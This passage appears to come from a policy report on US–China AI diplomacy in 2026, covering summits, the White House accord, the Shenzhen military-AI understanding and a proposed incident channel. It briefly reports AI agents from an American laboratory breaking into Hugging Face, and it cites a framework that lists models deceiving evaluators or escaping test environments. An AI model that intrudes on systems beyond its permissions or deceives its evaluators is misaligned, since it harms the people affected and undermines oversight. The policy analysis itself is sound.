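On 29 September Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It is between the American government and American companies, so it does nothing to restrain China. Before the summit, American officials had suggested that laboratories in both countries "police themselves" and share information about cyberattacks. The accord adopted only the self-policing part, and only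 for the American side.

### Beijing's position

In a speech at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing founded, Xi praised openness and said governments should make sure that AI is "always under human control". In practice, openness means China's open-weight models. On 28 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue with Washington an important pathway for global governance and said the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

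The most detailed Chinese proposal came days after the summit from Liu Chong, who heads a research centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), which has ties to the Ministry of State Security. The Korean journalist 최 summarises it from a South China Morning Post report in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*. Liu wants the two countries to develop a common vocabulary for AI risk before they try to write rules, and to keep some minimum cooperation going however fierce the competition becomes. They would have to agree on how much autonomy in a system is dangerous, which behaviour counts as a security incident, and when growing risk should lead developers to slow or stop training, but they would not have to share technology or adopt the same industrial policy.

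That last item matters most, because Liu, a researcher close to China's security services, was suggesting that the two governments discuss when to stop, though he did not say that the time had come. He opposed fixed red lines because the technology changes too fast for a clear boundary, and preferred responses that adjust as the danger grows. That is reasonable engineering advice, but it would be difficult to write into a treaty, since a state can argue indefinitely about whether a sliding threshold has been reached. Liu also argued that American companies should go first in disclosing risks because most of their best models are closed.

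Chinese officials already recognise many of the same dangers as American laboratories. The country's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists models that improve themselves, deceive evaluators or escape from test environments. Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed for *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* in The Indian Express, points out that the framework is guidance. China's binding rules apply to companies that offer AI services to the public. Regulators can inspect those companies' training data and algorithms, but neither Chinese nor American law gives independent evaluators the right, proposed by Amodei, to stay inside a laboratory while it trains a model.

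On 16 November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. The *Qiushi* article did not call for a slowdown, and some readers may take it as the journal's own opinion.

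Chinese commentary on the race was more confident. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators claimed that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Public boasting is a poor guide to what leaders believe. But if Xi's government believes China is gaining the upper hand and Trump believes the United States is more than a year ahead, then according to bargaining theory there is no deal that both would accept.

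### Shenzhen

On 16 November, three days before the next meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres, as Anthropic's policy paper had urged. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's H200 remained the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese customers were ordering few of them (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Beijing threatened countermeasures on 17 November.

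Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Only the first rule would clearly cover a drone that chooses its own target. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor it.

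In its written account, Beijing called for more coordination on AI risks and for keeping the technology under human control but did not mention the chip rules, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Shenzhen understanding is wider than the 2024 Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, its only source is one American official, whereas both governments had put the Lima statement in writing.

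That week, Trump told the APEC summit that the United States would not allow global regulation of AI, which he called "almost completely good" though it had "some bad elements" (VOA). He then told a Fox News reporter that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). The two remarks are compatible if he objects to international bodies but would accept a light arrangement with China. The Chinese government wants both international bodies and an arrangement with the United States, with the United Nations at the centre.

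The American president's condition about trillions of dollars is the clearest evidence yet of entrenchment, because he cited AI's market value as a reason to limit what he would agree to.

Bessent had a separate reason to refuse limits. He told CNBC that AI-based attacks came from Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an American laboratory. His argument leaves out accidents at home, which a country cannot prevent by staying ahead.

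### How quickly agreements followed events

| Event | What followed | Delay | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 11 months | None |
| First meeting of the Council of Europe's drafting committee, April 2022 | Framework Convention opens for signature, September 2024 | 2 years 5 months | Binding on states that ratify, once in force |
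| Biden and Xi agree to AI talks, November 2023 | Lima statement on nuclear decisions, November 2024 | 12 months | None |
| UN members adopt the Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Resolution creating the UN panel and dialogue, August 2025 | 11 months | No power over states |
| Call for red lines, September 2025 | Nothing by early December 2026 | More than 14 months | – |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | US–China dialogue, September 2026 | 4 months | None |
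| Hugging Face discloses the attack, July 2026 | US–China incident channel, September 2026 | 10 weeks | None |
| Amodei's call to slow down, September 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 | 17 days | Voluntary, companies only |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | Shenzhen understanding on military AI, November 2026 | 8 weeks | None, and unwritten |

The order of events in the table can make them look connected, but an agreement that came after an event was not always caused by it. The table does show that the quick results were not binding. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents was both quick and binding, but its purpose was as modest as that of the US–China channel.

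The results reached quickly have also been slow to take effect. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026), the two governments were still developing the incident channel on 12 November, seven weeks after the Washington summit, and also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models. A week later, The Straits Times described the arrangement as an agreement in principle to explore a mechanism whose scope was unclear. It also reported that the new US–China Board of Trade first met on 13 November, but did not mention any session of the AI dialogue that both governments had promised for that month.

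### Scoring the July attack

The Option Space sets out five conditions for a shock to produce a treaty, which can help in judging how far the July attack could have been expected to move governments toward one.

| Condition | The July attack | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| An institution that can convene governments and draft a text | The UN panel reports and the UN dialogue discusses; no body had treaty lawyers and AI experts working together, as the IAEA did for nuclear power | No |
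| A clear cause | OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents within days, and METR investigated independently | Yes |
| Harm across borders | The victim was an American company that serves users worldwide; Australia reported a separate breach | In part |
| Political interests that point the same way | Both governments wanted stable relations and feared attacks by third parties; neither wanted to slow down | For a channel only |
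| A workable response ready beforehand | Hotlines and accident reporting had precedents; nobody had a worked-out mechanism for pacing | For a channel only |

On this reading, the conditions around the attack were enough to produce a reporting channel but not a treaty, which is what happened. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because the scores were assigned after the event, and anyone who knew that a channel had followed would tend to find the conditions for one. The attack also did too little harm to show how governments would respond to a serious scare.

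The attack also brought none of the foreign pressure that Moscow faced after Chernobyl. The victim and the company responsible were both American, and the company published its own account. China had little reason to feel wronged and more reason to criticize American carelessness, as CCTV did in its post.

Governments adopted two binding conventions within five months of the Chernobyl accident. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December 2026, five months after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, but the channel still has no agreed threshold.

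### The attack or the trade truce

Trade explains the timing of the US-China AI talks better than the attack does. Trump and Xi agreed to resume the talks in May, two months before the attack. Reuters reported the planned dialogue on 21 July, one day after OpenAI concluded that its agents were responsible, which is too soon for the attack to have prompted the plan. Economic officials under the US Treasury secretary then held the talks at a meeting about tariffs. The AI items were part of an eight-point consensus that also included tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the two governments extended their trade truce at the same summit.

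The incident channel is harder to explain by trade alone, because a tariff truce does not require governments to warn each other about runaway software. Before the summit, American officials wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and early warnings. Bessent later listed uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists and other private groups among the subjects for future rounds. The July incidents gave officials a concrete example of what the channel was for, and the Center for American Progress thinks they made leaders on both sides more willing to engage.

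But the two governments might have chosen a channel even without the attack. Security experts from both countries had proposed safeguards modelled on nuclear ones for reasons unrelated to it. At the September summit, the governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, and in November their armed forces held talks on avoiding unsafe encounters, so the AI channel fits a general effort to prevent accidents between the two countries. Most likely, the truce led to the meeting and the attack helped set its agenda. Without the truce, the attack would probably have led to hearings and lawsuits in the United States but very little between Washington and Beijing.

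The next few months will help to separate the two explanations. The truce runs until 10 January 2027. If it collapses and the channel goes with it, the channel was mostly a product of the trade relationship. If governments keep building the channel through a trade dispute, fear of an AI accident must be part of the reason. A mild version of that test came in November, when Washington tightened the chip rules and Beijing threatened to retaliate. Three days later the presidents still met, and both sides spoke of keeping AI under human control.

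### Miami and the forecasts

The last scheduled meeting of the year is the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend (Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026)). As host, the United States cut back the G20's agenda, and according to sources in Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026), the summit would serve largely as a setting for the two presidents to meet. Tariff reductions and the future of the truce remain to be settled after Shenzhen.

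A related agreement from September is progressing slowly. The two armed forces are working on a memorandum to prevent accidents, but disagreement among Trump administration officials has delayed it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The AI channel depends on the same governments and raises harder questions about what information to share.

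Expectations of a treaty are low, and none of the analysts who commented on the 2026 talks gave a date for one. Before the September round, the Center for American Progress wrote that nobody should expect it to produce an AI treaty, but hoped for a shared definition of a serious threat and a working group on pacing. The summit produced a dialogue but neither of these. McGuire, who expects China to resist limits while it thinks it can catch up, said afterwards that the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. Sun Chenghao, a senior fellow at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told The Straits Times that the test of success was whether officials could turn the presidents' promises into working arrangements, so that not every dispute needed a summit.
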